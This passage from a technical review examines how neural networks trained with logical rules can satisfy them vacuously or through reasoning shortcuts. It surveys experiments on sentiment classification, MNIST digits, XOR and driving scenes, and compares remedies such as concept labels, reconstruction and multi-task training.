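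The same adjustment, called projection, can also be applied once to a finished network at prediction time. Hu and colleagues reported these accuracies on a standard set of film review sentences:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.2% |
| Plain network with a penalty for disagreeing with its own prediction for B | 87.5% |
| Plain network with projection | 87.9% |
| Distilled student | 88.8% |
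| Distilled student with projection | 89.3% |

Distillation appeared to contribute most of the improvement, and Hu and colleagues concluded that it had effectively transferred the rule into the network's parameters. The direct penalty, the closest of these methods to this report's subject, added only 0.3 percentage points. On two other sets of reviews, distillation improved accuracy by 0.3 and 0.7 points.

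Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with Hu and colleagues' code. To check how much the results depended on chance, they first trained the plain network 100 times with different random starting points, using labels for whole sentences only. Its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%. Hu and colleagues had attributed a total gain of 1.6 points to distillation, which is less than half of that range.

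They then averaged 100 runs of each method, using the original training data, which also had labels for individual phrases. They also reported accuracy separately for the A-but-B sentences, the only ones to which the rule applies:

| Method | All sentences | A-but-B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.7% | 80.3% |
| Distilled student | 88.0% | 82.2% |
| Plain network with projection | 88.7% | 89.6% |
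| Distilled student with projection | 88.8% | 89.1% |

Averaging reversed the conclusion. On A-but-B sentences, applying the rule at prediction time improved accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while distillation improved it by 1.9. The test set contains about 210 such sentences, so these gains are roughly 20 and 4 sentences. Applying the rule to the distilled student still added 7.0 points, so distillation had not transferred most of the rule's potential benefit to the student's weights.

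Krishna and colleagues also measured how far each network's predictions on these sentences were from the versions adjusted to fit the rule. This distance comes closer to measuring obedience than accuracy does, because it doesn't depend on the correct labels. It averaged 0.27 for the plain network and 0.26 for the distilled one.

A change with no connection to the rule had a much larger effect. Krishna and colleagues replaced the network's word representations with ELMo, a language model trained on a large amount of text that represents each word according to its context. The average distance from the rule fell to 0.13. They trained the following networks with labels for whole sentences only, so the figures are lower than in the previous table:

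| Method | All sentences | A-but-B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| Distilled student | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Plain network with projection | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| ELMo | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| ELMo with projection | 89.0% | 87.2% |

Distillation made almost no difference in this setting, and the difference was not statistically significant. The network with ELMo, which had never received the rule in any form, did better on A-but-B sentences than the plain network with the rule applied at prediction time. Adding the rule to ELMo improved accuracy by only 0.7 points, which was not significant either. After training on the reviews, ELMo's representations of the words before "but" resembled one another, as did those of the words after it, which suggests that the network had learned to treat the two parts separately.

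ELMo did not always make the rule redundant. The plain network with phrase labels and projection reached 89.6% on these sentences, while ELMo with projection but no phrase labels reached 87.2%. Phrase labels probably make the rule more useful, since applying it depends on judging the part after "but" correctly.

The study tests one rule on one small dataset with a simple network, and distillation is only one way to train with a rule. Its results for distillation are much weaker than those for the semantic loss on the grid or sushi tasks. Still, the study is a good reason to be suspicious of small gains from a few training runs, and to compare any method of training with a rule against simply applying the rule after training.

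It also shows that following an imperfect rule too closely can make predictions worse. Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each A-but-B sentence, and the raters disagreed on some, such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Applying the rule at prediction time helped most when the test included ambiguous sentences like this one. It reduced accuracy when the test included only the sentences on which the raters agreed most strongly.

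## Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

A high satisfaction rate can be misleading even when the rule has no exceptions. Many rules have the form "if P then Q", which is logically true whenever P is false. A network can therefore satisfy "if the image shows a shark, it shows a fish" by never predicting "shark". Gradient descent often produces this vacuous satisfaction because making P false is usually the quickest way to reduce the penalty.

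### The gradient on each half of the rule

Suppose a network gives P the probability a and Q the probability b. If the outputs are independent, the network breaks the rule with probability a(1 − b), so the semantic loss is

loss = −log(1 − a(1 − b))

Its gradients are

for P: (1 − b) / (1 − a(1 − b))

for Q: −a / (1 − a(1 − b))

At a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, these derivatives are about +1.23 and −0.41. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes P down three times as strongly as it pushes Q up.

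A network computes each probability p from an unrestricted number, the logit. A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With respect to the logits, the gradients are +0.26 and −0.037, so the push on P is seven times as strong as the other. In general, the ratio is (1 − a)/b, which exceeds 1 whenever a + b < 1.

The gradient for Q is also proportional to a, so the pressure to raise Q weakens as P falls. If the penalty acted directly on the two logits and nothing else did, Q would rise only from 10% to about 16% while P fell from 30% to 1%. The penalty would drop from 0.31 to less than 0.01, leaving almost no training signal.

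Strengthening the rule to "P if and only if Q" doesn't help, since making both false also satisfies it. From the same starting point, the gradients are +1.21 for P and +0.61 for Q, so training would lower both P and Q.

### When lowering the condition is correct

Lowering P is often the right correction. If a network classifies an object as a raven and as not black, the object is most likely not a raven, because there are far more non-black things than ravens.

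In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) measured how often this holds in an MNIST experiment like their comparison of "for all" operators. They used labels hidden from the network to check whether each gradient pointed the right way. With the product version of "if-then", which matches the semantic loss for a single implication, 92% of the gradient lowered conditions, and 99% of that part was correct. The Gödel version never lowers the condition. Only 7% of its gradient was correct, and it again gave lower accuracy than training without rules.

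Blocking the gradient on P therefore doesn't solve the problem. Only inputs for which P is actually true can teach the network Q, and the many other inputs can outweigh these few.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) demonstrated this with points in four clusters, each with its own colour and shape. The training data had labels only for shape, and the rule was "if blue, then circle". Most points were neither blue nor circular. Each of these points added a small loss, but together they lowered the network's score for "blue" until it stopped predicting blue for any point. With the reverse rule, "if circle, then blue", the network got some shapes wrong even though shape was labelled.

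Their remedy gives less weight to examples with small losses, for instance by squaring each loss. An irrelevant example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 has a semantic loss of 0.10, and a relevant one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 has a semantic loss of 0.60. Yet the irrelevant example pushes P down slightly harder, with a gradient of 1.05 compared with 0.91. Squaring the losses changes these gradients to 0.21 and 1.09.

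He and colleagues tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 photographs arranged into addition equations, with each class standing for a digit. With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 19% with a fuzzy penalty, 68% with the semantic loss and 86% with squared losses. On CIFAR-100, where the rules only linked classes to broader groups, accuracy rose from 23.0% without rules to at most 23.6%. The addition rules narrow down the correct answer much more, which probably explains the difference. They did not measure how often the predictions satisfied the rules in either experiment.

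### Learning the digit 6 from a rule

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment that distinguishes the two ways of obeying an implication. They removed the labels of all 6s in the MNIST training set and added the rule "if the image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, this is a 6". The network still had labels for 9s, and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the rule could in principle teach it to recognize 6s.

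They trained a small image network for 60 passes through the data and averaged five runs. They then tested it on MNIST and on USPS, a set of handwritten digits from US mail. Accuracy covers all ten digits, while the satisfaction rates cover only the 6s:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rule satisfied | MNIST "is a 6" | USPS accuracy | USPS rule satisfied | USPS "is a 6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
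| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% | 75.4% | 81.1% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 48.7% | 98.8% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% | 69.9% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Primal-dual (better of two versions) | 89.3% | 63.1% | 0% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0% | 25.6% | 8.8% | 0% |

DeepProbLog combines a neural network with a probabilistic logic program, and DL2 uses the distance-based losses described earlier. Every method raised the satisfaction rate on MNIST, but no network ever classified a 6 as a 6. The networks satisfied the rule only by not classifying the rotated image as a 9.

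Without the rule, the network classified 72.6% of the upside-down 6s as 9s. For those images, the rule's condition was true and the rule implied the correct answer, so the network could have learned the conclusion from them. The penalties mostly stopped it from classifying the images as 9s instead of teaching it the conclusion.

This is partly because none of the labelled images shows a 6, so the ordinary loss pushes the output for "6" towards zero on all of them. If the network gives "9" a probability of 0.9 for the rotated image and "6" a probability of 0.001 for the original, the ratio (1 − a)/b is 100.

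The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy. About one test digit in ten is a 6, so a network that never predicts 6 can't score much above 90%, and the DL2 network came close to that limit. To score that high, it must still have recognized most real 9s, so it had apparently learned to tell them apart from upside-down 6s, which is a finer distinction than recognizing a 6.

### Obedience on new data without the intended content

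The semantic loss network satisfied the rule on 98.8% of the USPS 6s, slightly more than on MNIST, while its overall accuracy fell to 48.7%. The high satisfaction rate is not enough to show that the rule generalized to data from a different source, because a network that never answers "9" would satisfy it on any image without knowing what a 6 looks like.

Much of the rule satisfaction on USPS didn't come from the penalty. The network trained without the rule already satisfied it on 81.1% of the 6s there, because it seldom read upside-down 6s as 9s. Vacuous satisfaction doesn't always transfer either, as DeepProbLog's drop from 78.0% to 8.8% shows.

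A better measure counts only the cases that test the rule. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) reports the rule's average satisfaction over cases where its condition has a non-zero truth value, along with the share of all cases where it does. If there are no such cases, the score is undefined rather than perfect. The paper also compares the score with that of random relations of similar shape, since some rules are easy to satisfy by chance.

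A similar calculation for the digit experiment lowers the satisfaction rate from 97.0% to 0% on the MNIST 6s and from 98.8% to 0% on the USPS 6s. When the network used the semantic loss, the condition was true for only 3.0% of the MNIST 6s and 1.2% of the USPS 6s, and the conclusion was false in all of those cases.

The experiment is a harsh test of soft penalties because the rule is the only source of information about what a 6 looks like, and every labelled image trains the network not to answer "6". In most applications, Q would be true in some of the labelled examples. He and colleagues expect the bias to do little harm when the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

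But some methods do learn the 6, so the test isn't impossible. The bias can also affect a condition that has labels, as the example with circles showed. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can satisfy a rule nearly 100% of the time without learning its conclusion at all, but they don't show how common this is in ordinary use.

### Learned weights for each way of satisfying the rule

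Li and colleagues proposed a penalty that keeps track of how the network satisfies a rule. It works as follows:

1. Rewrite the rule as a list of requirements joined by "and", each of which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". The digit rule becomes a single requirement, "the rotated image is not a 9, or this image is a 6".
2. Measure how far each alternative is from being true, as DL2 does.
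3. Give the alternatives weights that add up to 1, starting with equal weights, and take the weighted average of their distances. Combine several requirements in the same way.
4. At each training step, adjust the network to lower the penalty. Adjust the weights on alternatives to lower it too, which favours the alternative closest to being true.
5. Adjust the weights on requirements to *raise* the penalty, so that the network has to work on whichever requirement it violates most.

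The last two steps make training a minimax game, which minimizes the penalty over some quantities and maximizes it over others. The method also strengthens the whole penalty as the average violation falls, so nobody has to choose λ.

The earlier example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, shows why the weights might help. "Not P" is 0.3 away from certainty, and "Q" is 0.9 away. DL2 multiplies these distances, which gives 0.27, with gradients of +0.9 for P and −0.3 for Q. An equally weighted average gives 0.6, with gradients of +0.5 for P and −0.5 for Q. If a falls to 0.01, DL2's gradient for Q shrinks to −0.01, while the average's gradient for Q stays at −0.5.

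On MNIST, the method reached 98.8% accuracy and satisfied the "is a 6" part for 97.7% of the 6s. On USPS, its accuracy was 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a reference network trained with all the labels, and it satisfied that part for 75.2% of the 6s. The total satisfaction rate on USPS was 98.8%, the same as for the semantic loss and DL2. Among the 6s that the network read as 9s when upside down, the conclusion held for about 98% on MNIST and 87% on USPS.

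However, the method still allows vacuous satisfaction. If the weights fully settle on the easiest alternative, the penalty equals the smaller of the two distances, which is zero when P is false. Avoiding this depends on Q rising before its weight reaches zero. Li and colleagues report that the weights gradually reached the intended values for the 6s.

A later replication suggests this can fail. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the experiment with ten runs per method. Networks trained with the semantic loss again never satisfied the "is a 6" part, although they never read the rotated image as a 9. The learned weights, in an implementation based on the original code, also scored 0%. But training lasted only 5 passes through 10,000 samples, which may have been too few for the weights and the network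 to reach the intended solution.

Two other methods did learn the digit in the same short training. Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, satisfied the "is a 6" part of the rule for 92.3% of the 6s on MNIST and 42.4% on USPS. DeepStochLog, which writes rules as a probabilistic grammar, reached 97.7% and 56.6%. When the missing digit was 9 instead, the matrix method reached 65.6% and 19.4%, and DeepStochLog reached 96.2% and 10.7%. The networks' learning about the missing digit thus transferred from MNIST to USPS much less well than their satisfaction rates, which can stay high as long as the condition is false.

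Takemura and Inoue attribute their success partly to a direct link between each network output and one logical statement. They acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, since a system called NeurASP has the same link and scored 0%. Each system also needed its own encoding of the rule, which makes it harder to isolate the cause.

The learned weights also helped with other rules. Li and colleagues tested them on handwritten formulas, where two operators may not stand side by side, and on CIFAR-100, with the rule about groups of related classes from the DL2 experiments. The formula task used labels for 2% of the training data, and the CIFAR-100 task 10,000 labelled images and three types of network:

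| Task | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, DL2 | Accuracy, learned weights | Satisfied, no rule | Satisfied, DL2 | Satisfied, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 57.4% | 62.9% | 65.1% | 64.0% | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 51.0% | 32.6% | 53.4% | 63.0% | 31.2% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 46.6% | 45.3% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 78.4% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet100 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 51.4% | 39.7% | 62.2% | 88.2% |

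DL2 made violations more common in two of the four rows. In another task, predicting distances in graphs, it raised the satisfaction rate from 43.9% to 65.3%, but its mean squared error rose from 8.90 to 14.21. The learned weights improved both figures, to 69.0% and 7.09. These rules don't have a condition that the network can simply make false, so avoiding vacuous satisfaction can't account for all the improvement. The automatic penalty strength may also have contributed.

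### Concentrating or spreading the probability

The learned weights change how the alternatives in a rule affect the penalty. Two other methods change the probabilities of the assignments that satisfy the rule. Entropy regularization concentrates probability on a few of these assignments, while semantic objective functions spread it over all of them.

*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* discards the assignments that break the rule, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and adds the entropy of the resulting distribution to the loss. The same kind of circuit that computes the semantic loss can compute this entropy in one pass. A single variable contributes zero, an AND gate adds the entropies of its inputs, and an OR gate adds the uncertainty about which input is true to the average entropy of the inputs.

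This term improved the grid paths and sushi rankings described earlier, where labels indicated which valid output was correct. With an implication and no such labels, it can make vacuous satisfaction more likely. At a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the three satisfying assignments have these rescaled probabilities:

| P | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.86 |
| false | true | 0.10 |
| true | true | 0.04 |

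Lowering the entropy favours the assignment that is already most likely, in which P and Q are both false. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is about +0.11 for P and +0.29 for Q, so minimizing the entropy pushes both down. The semantic loss pushes Q up, but its gradient is only −0.037. The combined penalty would therefore lower Q if the entropy term had more than about an eighth of the semantic loss's weight.

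Ahmed and colleagues recommend the term because a network that guesses at random hasn't learned features that distinguish the classes. This is a good reason to make predictions confident, but a confident prediction can satisfy the rule and still be wrong for a given input.

Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, take the opposite approach. They define a target distribution that gives every satisfying assignment the same probability, and they penalize the network's distance from it. If f(s) is the network's probability for assignment s and the rule has n satisfying assignments, one version of the penalty is

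penalty = arccos( Σ √(f(s) / n) )

where the sum runs over the satisfying assignments. The penalty is zero only if the network gives each of them a probability of 1/n. The semantic loss, by contrast, is zero for any distribution that gives no probability to violations, including one that always chooses the same assignment.

They compared the two on the rule "exactly one of A and B is true", with a model that assigned probabilities to all four combinations. When the model started certain of one valid combination, the semantic loss left it there, with a final divergence of 4.01 from the uniform target. The new penalty reduced the divergence to about 0.00002. When the model started with equal probabilities for all four combinations, both methods came close to the target. The comparison favours the new penalty by design, since it measures distance from a target that only the new penalty aims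 for.

For the implication with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this penalty has gradients of about +0.38 for P and −1.44 for Q. It raises Q almost four times as strongly as it lowers P, so in this example it counteracts the pull towards vacuous satisfaction.

But a uniform target is wrong for most individual inputs. For the rule "exactly one digit class is true", it would pull every image's prediction towards 10% for each class, whereas much of the semantic loss's benefit when labels were scarce came from making predictions more certain.

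It also does little for the missing 6. The original and rotated images each belong to one of ten classes, which gives 100 combinations. The rule forbids the nine in which the rotated image is a 9 but the original is not a 6. In 90 of the 91 permitted combinations, the rotated image is not a 9, so the rule's condition is false. If probability were spread evenly over those 91, the rotated image would have only about a 1% chance of being a 9.

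Mendez-Lucero and colleagues let the target vary by input, so the target for images of 6s could give more probability to the intended combination. But choosing that target would require knowing which images show a 6, which the experiment withheld.

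## Obeying the rule with the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy a rule while misidentifying the concepts in it, even if the network doesn't make the rule's condition false. This can happen when a rule links several concepts to a label and the training data give the label but not the concepts.

Suppose a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network predicts two concepts from each image, "pedestrian" and "red light", but the training labels show only whether the driver stopped. Researchers often train networks this way because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The names of the concepts have no effect on training, so the "red light" output can respond to pedestrians as well as red lights and the car will still stop at the right times.

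For an image x with label y, the semantic loss in this setting is

−log Σ p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the combinations of concepts c that produce y under the rule. The loss is zero if the network puts all its probability on such combinations, whether or not they describe the image.

### Swapping 0s and 1s

The smallest example is the earlier task of telling whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. This is the exclusive-or, or XOR, of two bits. About half of the networks in that experiment swapped the 0s and 1s, and a network that does so still gets every label right. But the same readings fail on a new question, "are both bits 1?":

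| True bits | Bits the network reads | "Do they differ?" | "Are both 1?" | Correct answer to the new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no | yes |

This network has 100% label accuracy and a 100% satisfaction rate, yet it misreads every bit. Its semantic loss is already zero, so a larger penalty weight changes nothing. More training pairs don't help either, because the network already gets the label right in all four possible cases. The new question exposes the swap in two of those cases.

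### Defining and counting shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other but differs from the true one. Further training on the same labels can correct an ordinary mistake, which makes some predicted labels wrong, but it does not push the network away from a shortcut, because the shortcut already fits those labels as well as possible.

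To count shortcuts, they assumed that every image has one correct combination of concepts and every combination has one label. A map α can then describe the network by turning each true combination g into the combination that the network reads. If β(g) is the label that the rule gives to g, the map fits the labels when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of fitting maps minus one, since the correct reading also fits.

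*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, counts the possible shortcuts for two-bit XOR. If n combinations of bits share a label, a network that can learn any mapping may read each of them as any of the n, so there are nⁿ possible mappings. Two combinations are labeled "same" and two "different", so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts that get at least one combination wrong. One shortcut reads both 00 and 11 as 00, and both 01 and 10 as 01.

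The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the size of the task, but it falls sharply if the network must read each object separately with the same function:

| Task, with every combination in the training data | Shortcuts, any map allowed | Shortcuts, each object read separately |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 15 | 1 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,535 | 0 |
| Sum of two digits | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 0 |

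When the label is the sum of two digits, pairs of identical digits determine how the network must read each digit. Two 7s have the label 14, so a network that reads both the same way must read them as 7. For three-bit XOR, swapping 0s and 1s turns 000 into 111 and changes the label, so a network that swaps them no longer fits the labels.

These counts cover only networks that put all their probability on one reading of each input. If two maps fit, a network can mix them in any proportion and still get every label right, so there are infinitely many of these mixed shortcuts. A network that models its concepts as independent can represent only some of them.

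### When labels determine the concepts

The rule, the training data, the loss and the network's architecture determine which readings fit. Some rules allow no shortcuts. If the label is 2c₁ + c₂ for two bits, each combination has its own label, so correct labels require correct concepts. The stopping rule is much looser because three combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" lead to "stop". Each can be read as any of the three, so 3³ = 27 maps fit even if the training data include every combination.

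Each digit combination missing from the training data means one less constraint on how the network reads the digits. Suppose a network reads each digit separately and sees only two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit. Adding two more examples, a pair of 5s with the sum 10 and a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, leaves only the correct reading.

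In the 2026 introduction, Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a network that fits the labels perfectly must read every concept in the training distribution correctly, provided there is no shortcut in which the network is certain of its readings. The theorem also requires that splitting probability between concept combinations with different labels always reduces confidence in the label. Both the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators meet this second condition.

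Another result covers networks that fit the labels imperfectly. It applies when a network reads k objects separately and the rule gives a different label to each set of k identical objects. The sum of two digits qualifies because two 3s and two 4s have different sums, but two-bit XOR doesn't because 00 and 11 have the same label. The limit on the concept error then shrinks with the kth root of the label error, so for two objects, a limit ten times smaller requires a label error a hundred times smaller. The result also depends on the training data, because a network trained without pairs of identical digits can misread every digit and still get every sum right.

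### Penalties and reasoning layers have the same shortcuts

DeepProbLog uses the rule to calculate the label from the concepts, both during training and afterwards. This guarantees that the label follows from the concepts, but the concepts can still be wrong, so shortcuts remain possible.

Marconato and colleagues proved that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same shortcuts when a network is completely certain of its concepts. If those concepts lead to the correct label, DeepProbLog gives that label a probability of 1, and the semantic loss is zero. The penalty in Logic Tensor Networks is also zero, because fuzzy and ordinary logic agree when the concepts are certain. The methods can differ when a network is uncertain, and training with them can reach different solutions.

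The experiments on digits and XOR cover all three methods. Only the semantic loss doesn't use the rule after training. With that method, a small additional network learned to predict the label from the concept outputs. Logic Tensor Networks also train with a penalty, but then choose the label that best satisfies the rule. The driving experiment covers only DeepProbLog, so it provides less direct evidence about soft penalties.

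### Correct sums from misread digits

The first experiments used every combination of concepts, so missing data couldn't cause any shortcuts. For each method, Marconato and colleagues kept training networks until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. On three-bit XOR, all the networks had learned shortcuts. On sums of two digits, the share was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks had to read each object separately, the share fell to 0% in every case, as expected from the counts.

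The next experiment shows that separate reading isn't enough when combinations are missing. The training data contained only these sums, with the digits in either order:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

If the network reads 4 as t, it must read 6 as 10 − t, 8 as 12 − t, 2 as t − 2 and 0 as t − 4. All of these lie between 0 and 9 when t is between 4 and 9, so there are six possible readings of the even digits. The odd digits also have six, which makes 36 in total, of which 35 are shortcuts. The paper gives 49, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake.

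One of the 36 uses only the values 3, 5 and 7:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

All eight sums are correct, but every digit is wrong. For a new pair such as 0 and 1, the network would give the sum as 6. The trained DeepProbLog networks and Logic Tensor Networks did find solutions with only three digit values, and their concept scores were close to zero:

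| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

These are averages over ten runs, on new images of the same digit pairs. The semantic loss had the highest label score, but its labels came from the additional network, which can give the right sum even when the concepts break the rule. Its label score therefore doesn't measure how well the concepts satisfied the rule.

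### Driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. DeepProbLog had to read 21 concepts from each image, such as "road clear" and "red light", and use them to choose among four actions. By their count, about 10⁹⁰³ maps from the true concepts to the learned ones would give the correct actions, even if the data included every combination of concepts.

| Training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
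|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions and an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All of these | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The entropy term encourages the network to use a wide range of concept values. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3. A developer who compared only the action scores would therefore prefer the network with worse concepts.

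A network trained only to recognize the concepts, with labels for all of them, scored 60.3. The 39.4 should therefore be compared with about 60, not 100. The networks also scored only 71 on actions, so ordinary errors probably explain some of the gap. But for some actions, the network predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was, as one would expect from a shortcut.

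Shortcuts do no harm if the task never changes and nobody uses the concepts for anything else. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing the concepts under another rule with an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then drive on when someone is in the road. Explanations also become unreliable, since the car's stated reason for stopping would be a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian.

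### A shortcut that ruins later tasks

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, tested this kind of reuse by training DeepProbLog on two series of tasks. In the first, the network learned the four sums of even digits listed above, then all sums of two odd digits. The final test included new combinations, such as an even digit with an odd one. In the second, the network had to decide whether two objects had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. This series had five tasks, each of which introduced two new colours and two new shapes.

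The second series can produce a shortcut even if the network learns the first task correctly. Suppose it has learned to distinguish grey from red, and the next task contains only green and blue objects. It can reuse its "grey" output for green and its "red" output for blue and still answer every question in both tasks correctly, but it would then give grey and green objects the same colour label.

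Without concept labels, accuracy on the new combinations was only about 10% for digits and 25% for objects. The object test had four possible answers, so 25% is no better than guessing. Training had included stored examples from earlier tasks, a standard way to prevent forgetting. This preserved the networks' old answers but not the meanings of their concepts.

Adding concept labels to this method didn't solve the problem. Even with more labels, concept accuracy stayed between about 20% and 50%, because later tasks corrupted what the network had learned. A second method, COOL, also stored the network's earlier concept predictions and penalized changes to them. With labels for 1% of the training examples, about 30 per digit task and 12 per object task, COOL outperformed the first method on the new combinations by about 40 percentage points for digits and 60 for objects.

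In a third series, the sums did determine the digits, and the results show that a rule can be very useful when there are no shortcuts. DeepProbLog with stored examples reached 81% concept accuracy without any concept labels. A network that had to learn addition itself reached 53%, even with concept labels for 10% of the examples.

All the results with a built-in rule come from DeepProbLog. The semantic loss permits the same shortcuts, although its accuracies might differ.

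### Labelling some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Labelling every combination removes all shortcuts, but each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. If only some are labelled, a flexible network may identify the concepts correctly in those combinations and incorrectly in the rest. Processing each object separately helps because a label for one object then applies wherever that kind of object appears.

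The experiment with even and odd digits shows how partial labels can fail in practice. In theory, labelling only the 4s and 9s should be enough. If the network reads 4 correctly, t is 4 and all the other even digits follow, and the 9s do the same for the odd digits. These were the concept F1 scores with that remedy and two others:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
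|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Adding only the labels barely changed the results for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Networks trained with the semantic loss learned to recognize 4s and 9s but misread most of the other digits. Those readings can't all satisfy the rule, since a correct 4 requires a correct 6, and so on. The penalty apparently left many violations, while the additional network still predicted the sums correctly.

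Part of the difficulty may come from how Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings. They first looked for the best label scores, which can't distinguish a shortcut from the correct reading. A small validation set with concept labels would be a better guide, though it would require extra labeling.

A pretrained vision-language model can reduce the work of labelling concepts by hand, but such models make mistakes even on basic visual concepts. Another method needs only a few labelled examples of each concept and classifies new images by their similarity to these. It assumes that images of the same concept form clusters, which is less likely for crowded street scenes than for handwritten digits.

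### Training on several tasks at once

Adding a second task can rule out misreadings of the digits that fit the first. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3), labelled with their sums, their products or both. With sums alone, a network can get every answer right through a shortcut that classifies 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products exclude this shortcut, because it would turn 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, giving 1 instead of 0.

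| Labels | DeepProbLog, concept F1 | Semantic loss, concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks, concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

This is the best result for any remedy tested with the semantic loss when data were missing, and it required no concept labels. But someone has to find a suitable second task and label the data for it. The choice of task matters a lot. In the earlier example with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), the sums alone allow 60 readings. Adding a task that asks whether the first digit is larger leaves 15, and adding one that asks for the product instead leaves 4.

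In this example, asking all three questions leaves only the correct reading. The claim in the 2026 introduction that the sum and product are enough is mistaken, because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither.

### Reconstructing the input

Another remedy adds a second network that must recreate the image from the concepts and other features, such as handwriting style. If the first network labels both 0 and 6 as 3, the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. In the ideal case, this rules out every shortcut that maps different combinations of concepts to the same one.

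Reconstruction can't rule out a shortcut that only renames the concepts. For two-bit XOR, it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to 3, and one of those left swaps 0s and 1s. The task with even and odd digits also has a shortcut that gives every digit a different wrong value. It reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, and it reads 1 as 6, 3 as 8, 5 as 0, 7 as 2 and 9 as 4.

Reconstruction alone did not help in that experiment, and it lowered Logic Tensor Networks' label score from 98 to 76. It also makes training slower and more complicated. Recreating a street scene is far harder than recreating a digit, and may require information about where each object is.

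### Reading each object separately

Reading each digit or bit separately, which researchers call disentanglement, needs no extra labels and can greatly reduce the number of maps a network can learn. It eliminated every shortcut in the experiments with complete data. But a network can still swap 0 and 1 in two-bit XOR, and separate reading did not rule out shortcuts in the experiments with missing digit pairs, where all the networks already used it.

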